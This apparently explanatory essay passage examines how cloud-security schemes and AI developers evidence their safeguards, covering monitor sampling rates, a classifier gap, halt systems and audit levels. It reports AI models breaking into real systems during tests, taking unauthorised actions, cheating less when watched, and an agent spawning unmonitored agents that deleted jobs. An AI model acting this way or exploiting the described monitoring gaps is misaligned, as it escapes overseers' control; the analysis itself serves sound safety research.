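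FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall example to distinguish verification from validation. A provider that claims to block traffic with firewall rules must first show that the rules are in place (verification), then that the firewall is actually blocking traffic (validation). Assessors must inspect the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and may not simply review documents or screenshots. These requirements are a clear improvement on a status of "implemented".

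A completed validation entry in the Security Decision Record can confirm that a safeguard works or, if the provider has decided not to follow a rule, that a senior official accepted the reason. The provider must also explain the resulting risk to customers, so an attentive reader will not be misled, but someone who only counts completed entries could mistake an accepted exception for a working safeguard.

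#### Pass/fail criteria

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) required providers in the second pilot to set out "clear pass/fail criteria" for every indicator. The 2026 rules for the Security Decision Record do not repeat that wording, but FedRAMP tells assessors to find out what counts as failure and define it in their reports.

This matters because providers choose their own measures. For example, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires them to keep reviewing how effective their protection is against denial-of-service attacks, which are attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic, but the indicator sets no minimum level of effectiveness. A provider could therefore do the required reviews while its protection stayed weak. Assessors must also check that measures have the intended outcome, so they ought to object, but without a threshold it is hard to say when protection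 is too weak.

#### What automated checks add and miss

In machine-based validation, programs repeatedly check the running service. In the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required these checks at least every seven days, or every three days at the stricter level, and checks of human procedures every three months. Under the 2026 rules, a Class C provider must also supply up to a year of daily results, if available. Providers may not use generative AI output as a factual record of the system's state.

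A program that runs every three days can detect that someone deleted a firewall rule in April, which a yearly audit done in March would miss.

But repeating a check does not make it cover more. Suppose a program reads the company's staff directory, finds that all 400 accounts require a second login step, and reports 100%. If contractors' accounts are in a directory the program never reads, it will report 100% about 120 times a year and miss the contractors every time. FedRAMP warns assessors that a green status can hide missing accounts, incomplete inventories, faulty connections between systems, or a manual step that nobody carried out. The verifier that reported itself ready for fifty days without checking anything would presumably have shown a green status too.

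FedRAMP wants assessors to trace important results from the original data, through the code and thresholds, to the final report. They should also distinguish a check that reports a failure from one that is faulty, since a red result may mean that the check is working and has found a real weakness. A sensible addition would be to give the check a known-bad input, such as a test account without the second login step, and see whether the status turns red.

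#### What the pilots found

Platform28's *FedRAMP 20x Complete Guide*, by a company that sells cloud services, reports 26 complete submissions and 13 authorisations in the first pilot. The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) authorised the first group of services on 6 March and six more by 27 April. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators. This threshold gives every indicator equal weight, so those without automated checks could include the ones that matter most to a given customer.

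FedRAMP concluded that the approach adapts easily to higher levels of security, and that reviews went faster when providers defined failure clearly and assessors reviewed the code behind the checks. These results show that providers can get through the process, but the pilots were too short to measure whether the authorised services suffer fewer breaches.

FedRAMP also found that assessors were unsure how deep their testing should go and how much it should cover. SP 800-53A has long had terms for both, and 20x would probably benefit from using them. Until it does, two assessors could reach the same finding on very different amounts of evidence.

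### SOC 2

Private companies that buy cloud services often ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a service company's controls under standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them.

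A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls would meet the criteria if they operated as described. The controls have to exist on that date, so the auditor cannot give credit for the assistant's unbuilt log. But the auditor does not test whether the controls work consistently.

A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months. It lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. If the company requires written approval for every new staff permission, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 2,000 new permissions and look for the approvals. Even if all 25 have one, by the zero-failure bound, as many as 11% of all the new permissions could still lack approval.

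Some controls may not have been used during the audit period. If there was no emergency, for example, nobody used the halt switch, and the auditor may have to report that they could not test its operation. The overall opinion can still be favourable, so a customer who reads only the opinion would not learn that the switch was untested.

The company can also exclude its suppliers' controls, such as those of the data centre where it rents computers, and the auditor then assumes that they work. The auditor may also assume that customers do their part, for example by removing the accounts of staff who leave. The audit starts from the controls the company has chosen. Two companies with clean Type 2 reports may therefore have quite different protection, as may two Common Criteria products at the same level.

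One scheme can also accept another's conclusions as evidence. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to let providers reuse outside assessments such as SOC 2 Type 2 at FedRAMP's lowest level, with a temporary mapping to some of the indicators. This saves work, but any supplier the SOC 2 auditor left out stays unexamined unless someone checks it separately.

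### How the schemes fit the three statuses

None of the schemes uses the three statuses defined earlier, but the table gives the nearest match for each result.

| Result | Nearest status | Where it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm certificate | Tested, for correct outputs | Does not cover the handling of keys |
| Implementation under test | Built but not evaluated end to end | Laboratory results are still to come |
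| Module in process | Tested by a laboratory | NIST may still ask for changes or more tests |
| Module certificate | Tested, for a named version and settings | The product around it may be untested |
| Common Criteria certificate | Tested, for the claims in the security target | Important functions may be missing from the claims |
| Control "implemented" | Built, and probably connected | Implies no particular evidence |
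| Control "partially implemented" | None | The missing part may be trivial or essential |
| Control "planned" | Specified only | There may not even be a design |
| "Alternative implementation" | Any of the three | Describes the approach, not its state |
| "Not applicable" | None | Records a decision about scope |
| FedRAMP 20x indicator validated | Tested, if there was a threshold | The provider chooses the measures |
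| SOC 2 Type 1 | Built but not evaluated end to end | Also includes an opinion on the design |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Tested, for operation during the period | Often a small sample, with no stated failure rate |

These schemes are least suited to safeguards that sometimes fail even when they work as designed. Most of them test whether a requirement is met, which works for a permission check or an encryption module. But every classifier misses some dangerous requests, so the request classifier should be judged by how many it misses. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company runs its classifier on every request and reviews its performance each month, even if the classifier misses one dangerous request in five.

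The schemes also rarely include an end-to-end evaluation. SP 800-53A says assessors should be aware of how controls work together, but they can find every control on a list satisfied without sending a dangerous request through the whole service. The closest equivalent is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system as an attacker would. FedRAMP requires Rev5 providers in Classes B to D to include it in their yearly assessments. For Classes C and D, it also requires exercises that simulate a real adversary.

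## How do AI developers support claims about their safeguards?

Customers mostly have to rely on what the developer of a leading AI model publishes about its safeguards. The developer may describe the same safeguard as a plan in one document and as a working system in another, and the wording does not always make clear which it is.

### Plans and results

A safety framework is mainly a developer's plan for what it will do once a model has certain dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It covers abilities that future models might have. A system card comes out with a new model and reports how the model, and often its safeguards, performed in tests. A risk report covers a company's models as of a certain date and estimates how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. Some developers also want to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed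 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates plans from results fairly well. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the policy has had one list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another of measures it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic puts more ambitious goals in a roadmap and describes them as public goals, not "hard commitments". It puts results in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

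Anthropic does not completely separate existing safeguards from planned ones. A Risk Report may describe safeguards that Anthropic has in place or plans "to implement shortly", and in both cases Anthropic promises to act as described or report noteworthy deviations. The promise is reasonable, but the planned safeguards should not be given any credit yet.

Version 3.0 also dropped the lists of required safeguards for future, more capable models. Anthropic had found them too rigid, and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. A list is easier to check than an argument, though, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

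Developers can also change their thresholds. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons was AI that could "significantly help" groups trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the threshold had become AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well measure danger better, but changing a threshold when results are already coming in invites suspicion.

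OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is partly meant to satisfy laws in California and the EU. Most of it is in the present tense, which makes it hard to tell rules and intentions from working safeguards. On security, for example, OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness". The evaluations it names just before that are SOC 2 Type 2 reports, which do not measure how often a safeguard fails.

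OpenAI is more careful in other parts of the framework. It treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it accepts a risk, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. It also calls its approach to harmful manipulation by AI "exploratory", which suggests that some of the safeguards have only been specified.

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Companies generally set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept. The scores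 are older than the documents described above. They measure the quality of the plans, so a company could raise its score by promising a better test before anyone had run it.

### Where individual safeguards stand

System cards and technical announcements usually contain firmer evidence than frameworks. In the system card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that internal and external testers tried to defeat the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and concludes that doing so is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* includes controls that the company is still building to keep employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

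The table gives the nearest status for these and several other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Nearest status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: protection against cyber misuse | Tested | Internal and outside testers tried to defeat it |
| Anthropic: biological classifiers | Tested, but not connected everywhere | Before April 2026 they did not run on one large access route |
| Anthropic: monitoring of its own AI agents | Built but not evaluated end to end | Testers attacked one component, and coverage is partial |
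| Anthropic: controls against accidentally unprotected agents | Between specified and built | Still under construction |
| Anthropic: central logs of all critical AI development | Specified only, in February 2026 | A goal for when models become more capable |
| OpenAI: training without internet access | Tested | OpenAI's strongest models attacked it |
| OpenAI: central halt for frontier research | Built and connected | The published delay is 35 seconds, but a claim to have tested it needs more than that |
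| OpenAI: instant halt | Specified only | An aim |
| OpenAI: safety cases for training | Specified only, in September 2026 | Early guidelines |

Anthropic's account of how it monitors its own agents shows how easily a developer can overstate what it has tested. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company amended it to clarify what its red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) had covered. The testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

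In the full system, Claude models read records of what agents did, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by the security blog ai.rud.is, the main monitor examines 25% of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. All the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating that month happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

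The second stage loses cases too. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the same report, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Suppose the first stage recognises 95% of the bad actions it reads and the second stage keeps 40% of those. For traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance that a bad action reaches a researcher is

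0.002 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.00076,

or about one in 1,300. An agent could take about 900 such actions before the odds of catching even one reached 50%. A reader who knew only the first stage's 95% would have a very different impression. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other uses of agents inside the company.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's biological classifiers, which are meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, are among the industry's better-tested safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version had cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

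In August 2026, Anthropic's second Risk Report disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. On these platforms, contractors hired by outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the report gives figures of roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's policy had described classifier exemptions as being for trusted users. But only the vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the classifiers are meant to stop.

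The cause was a single setting, intended for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the recording of exchanges the classifiers would have flagged, so none of those exchanges reached a reviewer. Blocking and later review are supposed to be separate layers, but they failed together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did.

The effect of such a gap is easy to calculate for the request classifier in the earlier example. Suppose that it misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and that 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route on which it does not run. The share that goes unflagged is then

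0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021,

about 21 times the tested rate. Improving the classifier further would hardly change this, since nearly all the misses come from the uncovered route. Attackers who learned of that route would all use it, and the classifier would then stop none of them.

Anthropic needed to list every route by which people reach its models and send a known-bad request through each, because further tests of the classifier itself could not have revealed the gap. It could also have compared the number of exchanges on each route with the number of classifier decisions. The absence of flags was itself a sign of the problem. Some contractors were assigned to send dangerous requests, so a working system would very probably have recorded hundreds of flags on the platforms they used.

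Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short.

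That conclusion is probably right, but the review provides the weakest evidence about the transcripts most likely to include an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's transcripts would have been among the 378. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is still consistent with misuse in about 9% of the 378. The review's reliability also depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to mark. The conversations were short, but this is only partly reassuring because the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges and could have spread a project over many of them.

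The gap also undermined an earlier assessment. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as very low without considering the feedback platforms. The company now says the rating should have been "low", and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist. One had already turned up by the time the August report came out. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data had failed to remove them for several generations of models because of a configuration error that nobody noticed.

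### A simulation with a real internet connection

The second failure involved the assumption that the test environment was isolated. Testers measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks by giving it practice targets in an environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet.

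These environments belonged to outside organisations, so each side could easily assume that the other had checked the isolation, much as the Ariane and CrowdStrike engineers relied on assumptions about parts that others had built. A simple check is to have a program inside the environment try to reach an outside address that the testers control before each run, and to start the run only if the attempt fails. A second program can watch for outgoing traffic during the run. Neither check depends on how the model behaves or on what anyone has told it.

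The search for further incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent missed some. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was among those it missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress asked which models, periods and kinds of test the 141,000 transcripts covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. They were right to ask, because "three incidents in 141,000 transcripts" covers only the transcripts that the search found.

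Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. But a safeguard that works only if the model notices the testers' mistake is a poor substitute for isolation. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute is easy to confuse with these, but it did not involve a failure of isolation because the models were not isolated. The testers had deliberately given them internet access and relied on them to stay within the task. According to ai.rud.is, models took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

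### What a 35-second halt establishes

OpenAI also had a containment failure when a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's new safeguards, including offline training. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

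OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of its new isolation, and says that such testing continues. The models found several real weaknesses, including new routes to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. These findings show that the method can detect at least some failures, which a clean first run would not have shown. However, the result applies only to the models that took part. A model in training may become more capable than the ones that tested its environment, so the tests have to keep up with its capabilities.

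If containment fails, OpenAI relies on a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. To produce any output, a research job has to send a request to the computers that run the model. When someone orders a halt, Control Room marks the job as stopped, and those computers refuse its next request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time instead of looking them up on every request. OpenAI is trying to make the halt instant.

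The figure is useful because it specifies an effect and a maximum time, so a single halt that took 50 seconds would refute it. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and, unlike the unconnected halt switch in the earlier example, is on the path they all have to use. It also blocks all requests if Control Room itself breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with.

A reader can't tell from the figure alone whether 35 seconds is the longest delay in many trials or a maximum calculated from the design. A calculated maximum could be wrong if, for example, one group of computers stored permissions for longer than the designers intended. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many halts it has tried, under what load, and how long the slowest took. The claim that requests are refused during a breakdown needs a separate test, with Control Room deliberately switched off.

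The measured halt time also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would halt a process if its staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. If that rule still applies, output could continue for 30 minutes and 35 seconds after an alert, and the halt itself would take up only 2% of that time. The monitors can also pause a job directly, without this wait, when the risk seems serious enough, but the speed of the halt is irrelevant if no monitor detects the problem.

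Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. A program it started may keep running without further output, and a file it sent out remains outside the system. Even a 35-second delay in stopping can matter, because a job with a thousand copies of a model, each writing 100 words a second, could produce 3.5 million words of text and code in that time.

Finally, the 35-second figure applies only to research. In November, OpenAI was still extending Control Room to less advanced research jobs, and it says it has other ways to shut down the services its customers use. A customer who reads "OpenAI can stop its models within 35 seconds" might reasonably but wrongly apply the figure to those services.

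### Why AI evidence is harder to interpret

An AI model, unlike a rail signal, might behave better when it is being inspected. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on sabotage by AI systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

A good test result can mean only that a model understood what the test was for, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating, and then gave it a coding test that invites cheating. When they presented the test as an evaluation of whether models cheat, the trained model cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behavior in the evaluation. Presenting the test this way made no significant difference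 to the version from before this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to pursue high scores by any means and told it what the test was for, the experiment is not evidence that released models behave this way.

The zero-failure bound may not hold in real use if a model can tell tests from real use, because it may behave differently in each. Three thousand clean trials would then give a tight bound only on how often the model misbehaves in tests. Anthropic argues that awareness of tests only partly undermines its assessments. But thezvi thinks it undermines them much more in the case that matters most, because a dangerously misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) is the one with a reason to behave well when watched. The logic seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how likely such a model is.

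Developers can partly get around the problem by watching models in real use and by reading the reasoning that models write down before they act. This written reasoning is good evidence only if training has not rewarded models for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic found that a fault had repeatedly exposed the reasoning to the process that scores models during training. The fault affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. More than once, Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such faults, and then found more. It thinks the exposure substantially reduced how much monitors can learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning.

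An AI system's behaviour also changes with its configuration, often while the model stays the same. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Evidence that Fable 5 refuses a type of request therefore may not apply to Mythos 5.

Old instructions can have the same effect as a missing classifier. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Instructions left over from earlier work caused it to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and none of these agents were monitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without monitoring records. A thorough test of the same model with permission checks on would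 have given no warning of this.

When Anthropic reviews a new model before its staff start using it, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions made during training. The National Research Council committee's standard treats a modified system as a new system, so by that standard the evidence is about a different model. Waiting for complete tests of the final version would be safer but would slow development. As a compromise, Anthropic began with limited use of its newest internal model in places with better controls.

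### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is supposed to combine all this evidence into one argument that critics can examine. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI might make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside safeguards would stop it from causing one, it would behave safely even though it could do harm, and credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

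Developers have relied heavily on the argument that their models are unable to cause serious harm, which is the simplest kind to test. In its policy, Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage to depend on what models cannot do, and later ones to need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' tendencies. That change is already under way, as Anthropic's models now do too well on its clearest tests of whether AI can automate AI research for those tests to measure further improvement.

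Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made an early attempt at such an argument and published it with two reviews, one of them by the independent evaluator METR. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The August 2026 Risk Report has a more elaborate version. It divides harmful tendencies into those Anthropic knows about, unknown ones that would appear in many situations, and unknown ones that would appear only in particular situations. For each group, the expected harm is

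*p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the probability that the tendency exists, *h* is the harm it would then be expected to cause, and *u* is the fraction of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent. Adding the three products gives the total.

The arithmetic is correct, as thezvi grants, but most of the quantities can't be measured, and they depend on each other. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an unknown tendency that appears in many situations, and that safeguards would normally prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm would then be 0.1% of the possible harm. But if such a tendency has escaped every test so far, the model is probably good at hiding it, and the monitors may not catch it either. In that case *u*, the fraction of harm the safeguards fail to prevent, is closer to 1 than to 0.1, and the expected harm is up to ten times as high. Anthropic partly accepts this point, acknowledging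 that many of its claims would fail if the models turned out to be very good at acting covertly. It claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from tendencies of this kind.

The argument also relies on a list of eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code. In thezvi's opinion, addressing eight dangers that the developer thought of does not show that it could handle one it missed. Anthropic considers the list sufficient and maintained that its arguments probably still supported rating the overall risk "very low". It nevertheless raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. That decision was sensible, but it suggests that the company does not fully trust the argument, and readers have reason not to either.

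Safety engineers have criticised AI researchers for paying too little attention to what older industries learned about safety cases, often from failures. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet the customer was left believing that the work was essentially complete. A good safety case therefore begins with a search for reasons the system might be unsafe, and prominently shows which parts are unfinished.

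AI developers can reply that some of the older methods do not transfer easily to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Nobody has a theory of when a model will deceive its developers that is comparable to the one aircraft designers use to calculate when a wing will break.

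This reply is convincing for questions about what a model might want or hide, but much less so for the failures at Anthropic described above. Listing every access route, checking that a classifier runs on each, and confirming that a test environment is offline are ordinary engineering tasks that don't require a theory of how AI models think. The February 2026 Risk Report analyzed at length both biological risk and the classifiers meant to reduce it, but it assumed that the classifiers were on.

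## Who should check the evidence, and how long does it stay valid?

After a clean run on 3,000 requests, the request classifier counts as tested, whether its own programmers ran the test last week or an outside laboratory ran it three years ago. But the programmers had a reason to want a clean result, and the classifier or the service around it may have changed since the laboratory tested it. Independence and age are properties of the evidence, not of the component. For example, outside mathematicians might have checked a proof about the unbuilt log this month, while the only evidence for the connected permission check could be a year-old test by the people who wrote it.

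### How far the checkers are from the builders

Srivastava divides evidence into four levels of independence:

- I0: the team that builds or operates the system assesses it.
- I1: a separate team does so, but reports to the same managers.
- I2: the assessors work for the company but have their own reporting line, as an internal audit department might.
- I3: the assessors are an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

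Under R-BED, evidence about a possible serious harm may not come from I0 alone.

Reviewers further from the builders have fewer reasons to go easy on a system, but they also know less about it. The builders can look at anything and know which settings are unusual. A separate internal team needs access to the system as customers use it, and to the raw results of earlier tests instead of the builders' summary. An internal audit department also needs the authority to examine things the builders would prefer it didn't. Outsiders start with only the public product, so they need a contract that gives them access and lets them publish what they find.

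Independent evidence can still be wrong. Independent testers may find failures that self-assessment misses, but Srivastava treats this as an untested hypothesis for R-BED. There is some evidence for it elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

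The access outsiders need also depends on their task. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes three kinds of task. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning. They can test whether its conclusions are robust by using their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or they can supplement the developer's staff with expertise in a field such as biology. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, whereas examining the reasoning mostly requires documents. People who attack safeguards need a model with the safeguards on, but measuring what the model could do without them may require a version with less safety training.

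Outsiders who supplement the developer's staff help produce its evidence rather than check it. A statement that "outside experts took part in our evaluation" could mean that they produced evidence or that they checked it.

The Forum believes that outside assessment complements internal work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It notes that few organisations can do outside assessments well, and thinks assessors should receive only the information they need.

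### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more than that. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing, but their main argument is sound. An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and still mislead readers about the company's overall risk, for instance if they audit the best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal one. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to trust the result.

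| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the inside of key systems; safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in places they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
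| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they can report only that they found no glaring problems. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for such sceptics, including rival governments that want to verify an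 agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, but did not expect AAL-3 before 2027 or AAL-4 before late 2027.

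An audit's assurance level affects which gaps it is likely to find. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its feedback platforms. An AAL-1 audit of the public product would have found the classifiers working. AAL-2 auditors would have found the gap only if they had sampled those platforms. AAL-3 auditors would probably have noticed it, because every route to the models is in scope at that level.

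### Objections to outside audits

Brundage and colleagues accept that deeper audits cost more, and call their cost estimates very uncertain. They expect automation to bring costs down, and want to reserve the higher audit levels for the greatest risks. Leading developers could easily afford even several million dollars a year for audits. Brundage and colleagues worry more that only responsible companies will volunteer, and so bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid.

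Companies fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Proposed safeguards, borrowed from corporate mergers and other fields where outsiders handle confidential records, include having auditors work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, and split the material so that few people see all of it. Technical tools could let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but researchers have tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

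There are too few auditors. A lead auditor could hire specialists for each part of the work, or a large accounting firm could team up with a small AI evaluator. Many of the best experts own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding them all might leave too few experts. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

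An auditor paid by the company it audits may hope to be hired again, so its independence is at risk even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They want standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and a body that oversees the auditors. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They do not settle who that should be, and called for progress on the question by the end of 2026. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to independence. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, which is above both thresholds.

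These replies describe a system that mostly does not exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly constructed system could protect AI companies more than people. An AAL-1 audit would have that effect if a company advertised it without mentioning the level.

### A right conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

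Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey:

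- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had privately thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely, but nobody would call 40% "very low".
- Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, which could push answers in one direction, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.
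- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 had said that the chance was below 50%.
- The question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
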